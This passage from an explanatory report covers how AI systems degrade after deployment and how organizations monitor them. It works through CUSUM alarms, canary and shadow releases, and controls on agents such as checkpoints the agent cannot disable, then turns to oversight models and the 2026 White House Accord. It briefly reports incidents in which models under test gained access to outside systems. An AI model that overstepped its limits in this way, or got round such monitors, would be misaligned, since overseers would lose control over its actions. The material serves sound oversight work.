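- From August 5, the system sent some requests to servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, until a routine change in how the servers shared their load raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of August 31.
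- A wrong setting on August 25 occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code.
- New code, also from late August, triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates a model's code for the chips. The fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking it, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

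Anthropic began investigating only in late August, after weeks of complaints that had looked like normal variation in user feedback. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

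A test can easily miss a fault of this size. Suppose accuracy on the misrouted requests was 20 percentage points lower than usual. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. But the fault affected some users much more than others, because once a server had mishandled a request, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

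Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another round of complaints, the following spring, to three changes in the product built around the models. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long delays. Later that month it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every turn. In April it instructed the model to keep its text short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from this instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. By April 20 the company had restored a higher default, fixed the bug and removed the instruction.

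Deployers can cause the same trouble themselves. If an airline adds a new refund policy to the documents its chatbot searches and forgets to delete the old one, the chatbot may find either. The model hasn't changed, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

### An agent's memory fills with errors

Some AI agents store notes from earlier tasks and use them in later ones. Suppose an agent that handles invoices misreads an email and records that a supplier's bills need no approval. Every later bill from that supplier will go through unchecked, and the agent may write further notes that rely on the mistake. If each task has a 1% chance of leaving a false note and nobody removes these notes, the chance of at least one is 63% after 100 tasks and 95% after 300.

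An agent's memory also makes tests less informative about the system in use. Two copies of an agent that were identical at launch will behave differently after a year of different tasks, and testing a fresh copy reveals little about either.

There is much less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists memory among the reasons an agent's behaviour can drift, but doesn't measure the effect. Only 14 of the 262 papers on testing agents that it reviews deal mainly with whether results stay valid over time. Anthropic's bug of March 2026 made an agent lose correct information about its earlier work, and users found it forgetful and repetitive and noticed odd choices of tools. The bug shows how much an agent depends on its record of earlier work, but losing correct information is a different fault from collecting false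 information.

### How common and how large the decline is

The most quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the pairs of model and dataset they tested. They called this "AI aging". They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, which made 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on one year of data and testing it on later data. To measure the change in performance, they divided the later error by the error at the time of training.

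The models declined in very different ways. On the same weather data, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated rapidly. In other combinations of model and data, the typical error hardly grew but the worst errors did. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, so part of what looks like ageing can reverse by itself.

The average error of a fixed model depends only on the inputs it receives and their correct answers, so if the error grows systematically, P(*x*) or P(*y*|*x*) must have changed, even if the change was invisible on a graph. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from data drift because many models got worse on data chosen to have no abrupt changes. Their experiment does establish that some models are far more sensitive to small changes than others, and that a manager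 can't tell which by looking at the data.

The 91% figure also doesn't measure how many AI products in use will decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about tools for examining tissue samples, and treats degradation as a risk rather than a certainty. The figure comes from small forecasting models that nobody had deployed, and it counts the pairs that declined, not how much they declined on average.

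Studies of medical models suggest that slow decline is often small and that sudden events do more damage. The veterans' algorithm showed no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, where models that predicted deaths stayed effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. They also cite seven kidney injury models that kept their ability to rank patients by risk for nine years, although their calibration worsened. By contrast, *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts in the first months of the pandemic, until its users temporarily disabled it.

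Nobody has measured how common decline is across all AI systems in use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, confirms that performance can fall as patients, scanners, coding systems and workflows change. But hospitals are unusual in keeping the records such studies need. Much of the detailed evidence on products built on language models comes from a supplier that chose to publish an account of its own faults.

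### Why evidence from testing expires

A test result applies only to the system version and operating conditions that produced it. The email system's 92.5% test result still holds for a mix of emails with 10% complaints, but it no longer describes the company's inbox once that mix changes. Test evidence may therefore remain valid for years in a stable setting, or stop being valid as soon as a supplier replaces the model.

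How an organization updates its evidence that a system works depends on what changed. If only the mix of requests and complaints has changed, the company can calculate the new accuracy of 85% without another test, but only if it recorded accuracy separately for each type and not just the overall 92.5%. If the model or its instructions have changed, the organization can rerun the old test, provided the test cases still resemble real ones. If the right answers themselves have changed, it needs new test cases with new answers.

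There is usually no sign that a system's test results are out of date. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call this a "silent failure": the system keeps making predictions without any warning that the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The outcomes needed to test the system again can also take a long time to arrive. In Kopanitsa's study, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had deteriorated, but a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. A bank that makes five-year loans has to wait much longer to learn how many borrowers repaid in full, and that evidence describes people who applied at least five years earlier.

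## How does continuous monitoring work?

An organization has to set up its own way to detect when an AI system's test results are out of date. Reliability engineers do this in a cycle. They define what counts as a failure, measure how often failures normally happen, choose signals to watch and set an alarm threshold. After an alarm, someone finds the cause, restores or repairs the system, tests it again and records what went wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. It often relies on totals collected over days or weeks rather than on reviewing single outputs.

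### Defining failure and setting a baseline

A company might use an AI system to read 2,000 invoices a day and enter them in its accounts. A misspelled street name is a nuisance, a wrong amount costs money, and a wrong bank account number may send a payment to a stranger. If the company counts all three kinds of error together, a fall in misspellings can hide a rise in misdirected payments.

Weighting errors by severity can still hide the difference between one serious error and several minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and Pan and colleagues likewise measure risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. With these weights, one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, the same as four low-severity violations (0.04 × 0.25). Few managers would treat these as equal, so the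 company should track each severity level separately. It should investigate even a single payment to the wrong account, but misspellings only if they become more common.

The baseline is the system's failure rate during normal operation. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreement on which deviations would trigger a review.

A short baseline period can give a misleading estimate of the error rate. Reviewers who check 200 invoices a day see 1,000 in a working week. If the true error rate is 2.5%, they will find 25 errors on average, but they could easily find 20 and conclude that the rate is 2%. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when people set alarms from such estimates in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*. In every scenario they examined, 40% to 60% of the alarms went off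 falsely more often than intended. If nothing had gone wrong during the baseline period, the usual formula produced an alarm that the first failure would set off.

### Choosing what to watch

The most direct way to monitor a system is to have people check a random sample of its cases. The sample has to be random because reviewers who look only at cases the system marked as uncertain will never see the mistakes it made with high confidence. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that if a system reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists should read a random selection of the X-rays it classified as normal. Incident reports alone would probably not be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

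When the true answers come late or cost too much, organizations use proxies. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried three of them at two British hospital trusts, running two commercial AI tools on old chest X-rays. They looked for unusual images, changes in how often a tool reported each finding, and changes in how often human readers accepted its output. Most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix, and the tools' outputs stayed largely stable. Readers' agreement with the AI held steady at one trust but rose over three months at the other.

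No supplier had updated the tools, and Luis and colleagues suspected that the rise in agreement reflected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The readers may instead have learned what the tools were good at. With four readers at each trust and no true answers to compare with, the proxy could show that something had changed but not whether it was for the worse. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) warns that proxies may also miss drift that matters to patients.

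Simply counting how often a system runs can reveal a failure. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own medical imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weekly count for two of them fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change in the clinic's technical systems had cut the connection. Accuracy tests would not have detected either problem. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such gaps from radiologists who were waiting for results.

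Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal failures nobody had thought to define. However, Rao and colleagues' participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, so that answers would come mainly from unhappy users. Complaints can also be hard to interpret. In spring 2026, as in 2025, users of Anthropic's programming agent described very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) reported on the complaints on April 14, six days before Anthropic finished the repairs. Complaints are therefore better for deciding where to look than for estimating how common a fault is.

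### Setting the alarm

Suppose the invoice system's normal error rate is 2%, and the company wants to know if it doubles to 4%. Reviewers check 200 random invoices a day, so they find an average of 4 errors a day at the normal rate and 8 at the doubled rate. One day's count can't reliably show whether the rate has doubled, because even at the normal rate, reviewers will by chance find 8 or more errors on about one day in 20.

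The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up the evidence from successive days. It keeps a running score *S*, which starts at zero, and updates it every day:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *X* − *k*)

Here *X* is the number of errors found that day, and *k* is a reference value between the normal count and the higher count that monitoring is meant to detect. The alarm goes off when the score *S* ≥ *h*. Good days lower the score, but never below zero, so a long run of them cannot hide a later decline.

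For counts like these, Heidema and colleagues give *k* as the difference between the two averages divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. Here, *k* = (8 − 4)/ln(8/4) = 4/ln 2 ≈ 5.77. A daily count above *k* is better evidence for the doubled rate, and a count below it is better evidence for the normal rate. If the reviewers find 5, 9, 8, 9 and 9 errors on successive days, the daily values of *S* are 0, 3.23, 5.46, 8.69 and 11.92. With *h* = 10, the alarm goes off on the fifth day, although no single day had more than 9 errors.

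After the error rate doubles, *S* rises by 8 − 5.77 = 2.23 a day on average, so it reaches 10 after about 4.5 days. The system makes 40 extra errors a day across all 2,000 invoices, so it has made about 180 by the time the alarm goes off.

The choice of *h* determines how often false alarms occur. Because the company is looking for a doubling of the error rate, each point of *S* doubles the weight of the evidence. When *S* reaches 10, the counts since it last stood at zero are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely at the 4% rate as at the 2% rate. A result in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) implies that with *h* = 10, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,024 days, or nearly three years. A simpler rule that raises an alarm on any day with 12 or more errors would produce a false alarm about once in 1,100 days, but it would take about 9 days to detect the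 doubling, twice as long as CUSUM.

This calculation makes several approximations:

- It treats errors as independent, so that the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare and unconnected events.
- It assumes that reviewers catch every error in their sample, which real reviewers do not.
- It ignores overshoot, the amount by which *S* jumps past *h* instead of landing on it. With a standard correction, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses, the delay is nearer five days.
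- It takes the baseline as known. If the true normal rate is 2.5% and not 2%, the guaranteed average time to a false alarm drops from 1,024 days to about 16.

An organization that can't rely on the formula can set *h* by simulation, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes. Analysts simulate many runs in which nothing has changed, record the highest *S* in each, and choose an *h* that only a small share of the runs exceed. Luis and colleagues used this approach to give each of their tests a false-alarm chance of about 5%. But they ran two tests, one for an increase and one for a decrease, on every finding that a tool could report. A tool with 20 findings would therefore have 40 tests. If those tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

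### How the review budget sets the delay

If the company cuts its reviews from 200 a day to 20, everything that depends on the sample, except the threshold, also shrinks by a factor of ten.

| | 200 checks a day | 20 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found per day at the 2% rate | 4 | 0.4 |
| Errors found per day at the 4% rate | 8 | 0.8 |
| Reference value *k* | 5.77 | 0.58 |
| Average daily rise in *S* after the change | 2.23 | 0.22 |
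| Days until the alarm (*h* = 10) | 4.5 | 45 |
| Extra errors by then | 180 | 1,800 |

The guarantee of at least 1,024 days between false alarms holds for both budgets. Lowering the threshold recovers only a little of the lost time. With 20 checks a day and *h* = 7, the alarm comes after about 31 days, and the guarantee falls to 2⁷ = 128 days.

Better statistics would not help either. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) sets out a classical limit on how fast any test can detect a change. The delay is at least ln(*γ*)/*D*, where *γ* is the average time between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence that each observation supplies once the change has happened. With 200 checks, a day's count supplies 8 ln 2 − 4 ≈ 1.55 units of evidence. For a *γ* of 1,024 days the limit is 6.93/1.55, or about 4.5 days, which is what CUSUM already achieves. (The limit is exact only when false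 alarms are very rare.)

So the company can detect the change sooner only by checking more invoices, accepting more false alarms or finding a more informative signal. Some signals are far more informative than a count of errors. The same paper estimates that 33 measurements, taken at each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, together supply about 3.5 units per token. In theory, a monitor using them could detect within 1.3 tokens that a model has begun to invent things, but it would also raise a false alarm every 100 tokens, or every few sentences.

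Managers set the review budget, and in this example its size matters more than any choice the analysts make. Cutting 180 checks a day saves perhaps a day or two of staff time, but adds about 1,600 errors each time the error rate doubles. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much harm an error does.

### From the alarm to the cause

An alarm can go off even when the system has not changed, because a stricter reviewer or a new way of drawing the sample can raise the number of errors found when the system is making no more than before. Once investigators have ruled this out, they can compare the date of the rise with the record of recent changes, and break the errors down by supplier, type of invoice and software version.

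Reviewing failures together can reveal a cause that is hard to see in individual cases. A Mayo Clinic algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. The specialists who used it filed tickets, but each failure looked unique. When it failed, they had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median time for a case from 19 minutes to 44. At the annual review, Cook and colleagues examined the failures together and found that most came from a new type of CT scanner. The algorithm still worked on many scans from these machines, but it failed on very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced.

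Investigators also need records that go back far enough. Luis and colleagues could report on images and AI outputs at only one of their two trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and they extracted the other trust's data too late. With 20 checks a day, the invoice company's alarm would go off after 45 days, when a 30-day log would no longer cover the start of the problem.

### Restoring the service and testing it again

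The invoice system keeps making 40 extra errors a day while people look for the cause, so the company should limit the damage first. It can send the affected invoices to staff, switch the system off, or roll back to an earlier version. A rollback works only if the new version caused the problem. If suppliers have changed the layout of their invoices, the old version will probably misread them too. A deployer that rents a model also needs the model's supplier to keep the old version available. arc42's *Canary deployment*, a guide for software architects, recommends rehearsing the rollback to confirm that it finishes within a set time, such as 60 seconds.

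Staff can sometimes fix a problem without changing the model. At the Mayo Clinic, they stopped sending the largest images and thinnest slices to the artery algorithm, which had often spent more than an hour on them before failing. Meanwhile, developers worked on a new model that could handle them. The clinic retired the prostate algorithm that had lost its connection because it was already using an alternative.

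Revalidation means testing a system again after something that its earlier results depended on has changed. An organization can decide in advance which events require it. Changes to the model, the software around it or the right answers are obvious triggers, and there are others:

- A new kind of input appears. The Mayo Clinic's software raises an alert when it meets an unfamiliar model of scanner or a measurement outside the range seen before.
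- The system changes itself. Pan and colleagues want developers to treat every update that a self-improving system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests.
- Someone repairs a fault.

After a repair, the old tests should still pass, and the cases that failed should become new tests. Then the company needs evidence from real use that the error rate has come down. It can get this by running CUSUM in reverse, adding *k* − *X* each day instead of *X* − *k*. If the rate is back at 2%, the reversed score rises by 1.77 a day and reaches 10 after about 5.6 days, which is longer than it took to detect the fault.

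The company can also make the ordinary alarm more sensitive for a while by starting the score above zero. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance* did this to get earlier signals when it applied CUSUM to daily counts of patients during the 2009 pandemic. If the invoice company restarts at *S* = 5 after a repair and the repair has failed, the alarm comes after about 2.2 days instead of 4.5. The higher starting score also causes more false alarms in the first days.

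### Recording the cause so that it does not recur

Fixing a fault and preventing the next one are different tasks. Updating Air Canada's chatbot, for example, would correct one answer. To prevent similar errors, someone would also have to find out how that answer came to differ from the policy page and whether other answers had the same problem.

Reliability engineers organize this work in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Staff report every failure in a standard format, someone finds the cause, and someone with authority changes whatever allowed it to happen. Pan and colleagues want each record to include the system's version, how much it was in use, the severity of the failure and the action taken. The organization can then compare failure rates before and after the action. Without data on use, accounts of incidents can suggest causes but can't show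 whether anything has improved.

The Mayo Clinic's process has most of these parts. Anyone who reviews an algorithm's output can file a ticket. Software sorts the tickets by severity, and IT staff look for the root cause and tell the person who filed the ticket when the problem is resolved. Some of the corrective actions involved people. One algorithm's results suddenly attracted far more clicks than usual because a new user was approving results they did not need, so the team rewrote its training materials. After the scans with the changed description went missing, Cook and colleagues concluded that monitoring has to involve the technologists who can change such descriptions.

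### Trying a new version on a few users

Many failures begin with a change to the system, so a company can catch them before they affect most users by releasing the change to a few users first. Engineers call this a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* notes that releasing a change to everyone at once also exposes everyone to its defects.

Engineers compare the trial group with a control group that uses the old version at the same time. An article by Google engineers in ACM Queue (2018) describes a tool that automates this comparison. The tool tests only whether the trial group is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether either is working well. This keeps a problem that affects both groups equally from being blamed on the new version. But if a new invoice layout increases errors equally in both versions, the comparison won't detect the problem, so a canary release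 doesn't replace the CUSUM alarm.

With the same number of checks, a trial reduces how many extra errors a faulty new version makes before reviewers detect the problem. Barking Iguana's *Shadow, Canary, or Linear*, a post on an engineering blog, gives 10% as a typical share, which for the invoice company is 200 invoices a day. If the new version has a 4% error rate, it makes 4 extra errors a day, compared with 40 if it handled every invoice. Reviewers who use all 200 of their daily checks on the trial still need about 4.5 days to detect the problem, but the system makes 18 extra errors in that time instead of 180. The drawback is that nobody checks the other 1,800 invoices each day during the trial.

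Before each expansion, the trial needs enough cases for a fair comparison. arc42 suggests testing the alarm by releasing a deliberately faulty version, for example one with a 5% error rate. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), which drew on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends setting the thresholds for each stage beforehand. Otherwise, managers who are keen to release may decide that whatever result they got is good enough. The Mayo Clinic first checks that scans reach a new algorithm and that it runs fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it, and the clinic typically releases it at one site before the others.

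In a shadow test, the new version runs alongside the old one on the same cases, but users see only the old version's output. This carries almost no risk to users, though the company pays for the extra computing. It also saves reviewers' time. If the two versions agree on 95% of the 2,000 invoices, reviewers need to check only the 100 on which they differ. When both versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the other 1,900 invoices don't affect the difference between their error rates. However, a shadow test can't show how people would respond to the new version.

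Neither method is likely to find rare faults. If the new version makes a serious error once in 10,000 invoices, a five-day trial with 200 invoices a day has about a 10% chance of producing at least one.

### What changes with agents

Suppose the company now lets an AI agent pay the invoices as well as read them. The agent opens an email from a supplier, updates the supplier's bank details, approves an invoice and pays it. Each action is ordinary, but someone who had faked the email would want the same sequence. A reviewer who compared the payment with the invoice would see matching amounts.

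Monitoring an agent therefore has to cover whole sequences of actions. Pan and colleagues suggest fixed rules to block clearly forbidden actions and a monitor to check for sequences inconsistent with the task. The log should include what information the agent retrieved, which tools it used, what it stored in memory, which permissions applied and where a person stepped in. Rao and colleagues' participants noted that this information is difficult to collect when the parts of a system run in different places. Even with good logs, Pan and colleagues say, it is still hard to work out what kind of fault occurred and where.

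An alarm after 4.5 days is also too late to stop an irreversible payment. Pan and colleagues want every action with outside effects to pass through a checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter. The checkpoint compares the action with the agent's permissions. Depending on the risk, it may then keep a fuller log, pause the agent, ask a person to confirm, block the action or isolate the system. When one agent delegates work to another, the checkpoint should use the original authorization, because a summary passed from agent to agent can omit the authorization's limits. Useful measures of such controls include the time needed to contain a problem and the share of unsafe actions stopped before they had any outside effect.

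Trials and rollbacks are harder too. A shadow copy of the agent must not make real payments, or suppliers would be paid twice, so it has to run against a simulated payment system that may behave differently from the real one. Rolling back to last month's version doesn't recover a payment, and it doesn't remove false notes from the agent's memory unless the company restores the memory as well.

Finally, agents' failures are often not independent. Suppose an agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, and a second agent checks its work but misses 5% of the errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25% of invoices would end up wrong. But two agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases. If the checker misses half of the first agent's errors, 2.5% of invoices will be wrong, ten times as many.

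The alarm is also less reliable when errors depend on one another. One false note in an agent's memory can cause a run of errors, so the daily counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. Pan and colleagues found this excess variation in the records of self-driving cars, where the variance of the monthly counts was about twice the Poisson value for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. If the invoice system's errors always came in pairs, but the sample still averaged 4 a day, the guaranteed time between false alarms would fall from 1,024 days to 32. The company could count each pair as one failure, since it has one cause, or use its own records of how errors cluster to simulate the counts and set the threshold.

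## Who in the organization is responsible, and what do the rules require?

When organizations divide risk management among departments, they decide who must respond to an alarm about an AI system and who may switch the system off. Laws and standards add duties, some binding and some voluntary, and they differ in who checks compliance.

### Three lines and a board

Many organizations follow the three lines model, which spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began recommending it to banks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains the model and how AI companies could use it.

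- The first line is the lending department, which runs the system and earns money from it. It manages the risks from day to day, so its staff check samples of decisions and respond to alarms.
- The second line is the bank's risk and compliance staff. They might set a limit on the system's error rate, check whether the lenders keep to it and challenge their methods. They have expertise that the lenders lack, but they still belong to management.
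- The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that is independent of management. It examines the work of both the lenders and the risk staff, and reports shortcomings to the board of directors.

The board oversees management, but its non-executive directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. Schuett therefore argues that these directors need an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to the executives.

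Directors also have a legal reason to want good information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Your Board Needs a Plan for AI Oversight* notes that American courts long held directors liable only for a "sustained or systemic failure" of oversight, but that more recent cases recognize a broader set of conditions. One of these cases, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders who sued, the board had no committee on food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report contamination to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was essential to the company's business and the directors appeared to have made no effort to monitor it. If a company sells AI models, a court could similarly ask whether its board tried to monitor them.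 In 2023 another Delaware court held that executives also owe a duty of oversight, each within their own area.

Schuett wants responsibility in an AI company's first line to run from the research lead or product manager up to a single executive, because splitting it between several executives can dilute it. In the second line, a chief risk officer would answer for the whole risk management process. Schuett advises large technology companies to expand their existing risk teams, which deal mostly with lawsuits and reputation, rather than set up a separate AI risk team, since each team might assume the other was handling a problem. Large technology companies already had internal audit teams in 2022, but these often neglected AI's risks to society, and smaller laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

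Internal auditors would test the company's rules as well as read documents. If a company requires its researchers to assess the social impact of each model, for example, the auditors would look for ways to get around that rule. They could also hire outsiders to attack a model and see whether the lenders or, in a laboratory, the researchers and risk staff had missed anything.

### Where the three lines break

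Banks had risk departments and auditors before 2008, but they did not prevent the financial crisis. Schuett reports several explanations from research on finance. People who run a profitable activity often gain more from profit than from caution. Risk staff who work closely with them may come to share their attitudes, or may not know enough to challenge them. Internal auditors can also lack the necessary skills, and people in other industries often complain that auditors intervene too late. Having several lines of defense can also make everyone feel safer than they are, since each group may rely on the others.

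Another weakness is that risk staff may see only what the people they supervise choose to show them. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a system has 1,000 dangerous faults over its life, and each line catches 80% of the faults it has evidence of. If all three lines could see everything and worked independently, 200 faults would get past the first line, 40 past the second and 8 past the third. Now suppose the risk staff and auditors rely on the first line's reports, which contain evidence of only 50 of the 200 faults it missed. They would catch 48 of those 50 but none of the other 150, so 152 faults would escape instead of 8. The bank would gain more from letting its auditors draw their own sample of loan decisions than from adding a fourth line that read the same reports.

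The model's popularity is not good evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model worked for organizations that followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the audit may simply have reassured them.

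Schuett still recommends the model, mainly because someone whose job is to look for ineffective practices will probably find some that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is plausible, but it supports having good auditors more than having any particular number of lines of defense.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised the US government a similar arrangement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the Trump administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Donald Trump signed it with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. It followed a series of incidents in which models under test had gained access to outside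 systems. The Accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
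3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord assigns the independent check to an outside firm, whereas the three lines model assigns it to internal audit. Schuett had argued that external auditors should supplement internal audit, not replace it, because they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and an audit usually covers a single point in time. The public can more easily trust an outside auditor, but only if it is really independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that had helped design its controls, or define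 the audit so narrowly that it missed the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

Nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, and it may change less than it appears to, since the companies already followed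 several of its practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It also told the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The original Accord had no dates, but on December 3 the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

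| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

As of early December 2026, none of these dates had passed, so it was too early to judge compliance. The commitments are easier to meet than they sound. A company can hire an auditor by the end of December, a month before it has the standards that the auditor would test, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

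The government's own ability to check AI systems is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

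### Matching accountability to control

The person listed as responsible for a system on an organization chart may have no control over it. Grote and colleagues address this problem with a theory of control and accountability. They define control as understanding what a system is doing and being able to predict and influence it. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone, such as an employer, regulator or court, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Grote and colleagues expect risk to fall when the same people have both control and accountability, because control enables them to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so.

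Accountability for an AI system's errors and the control needed to prevent them can fall to different parties. Suppose a hospital pharmacist must answer for every dose that an AI system recommends but can't see why the system chose it. The pharmacist wants to prevent errors but lacks the means. The company that built the system could make it show its reasons or flag doubtful cases, but has little motive to do so if the pharmacist takes the blame. Both problems arise because the company controls the system but has passed accountability for its errors to the pharmacist.

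Who should answer depends, in this theory, on how far a system adapts and acts by itself:

| The situation | Who can still control the outcome | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can understand the system and correct it | Users | Users, while developers answer for giving them the means |
| The system is too complex for users to follow | Developers, for example by freezing it once it is accurate enough | Developers |
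| Developers can't fully predict it either | Developers in part, by limiting where and how it operates | Developers |
| Executives push developers beyond what they can control | Senior management | Senior management |

Developers can limit where a system operates, for example by preventing a face recognition system trained on well-lit photographs from making decisions about dark ones. They can also choose a less capable system that they can control. Grote and colleagues cite research on teams that competed to build a sociable chatbot for Amazon's Alexa. The teams had to keep conversations engaging and within acceptable limits, and most relied on scripted rules instead of large language models.

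Some evidence supports parts of the theory. In one study that Grote and colleagues cite, accountability caused less stress among employees who had more control over their own work. Other research found that making people accountable for a decision reduces their biases only if they understand those biases. But nobody has tested whether matching control to accountability makes AI systems safer. The theory also applies best when one group clearly has control, and often a data provider, a model developer, a cloud company and a deployer each have some.

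Grote and colleagues propose that everyone involved negotiate who is responsible, and keep negotiating as the system changes. They describe a company whose data scientists were building a hiring tool and needed managers' assessments of their employees. The human resources team had to persuade the managers to share the data, explain the legal limits to the data scientists and set a new company-wide standard for evaluations. Negotiation can work inside one firm, but a clinic that buys a model from a very large supplier usually has to accept the supplier's terms, including any clause that makes the clinic answerable for errors. The theory allows for regulators to reduce such differences in power, and it is hard to see why the supplier would negotiate without regulators.

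### The moral crumple zone

When accountability and control do not match, the person nearest to a failed system often takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

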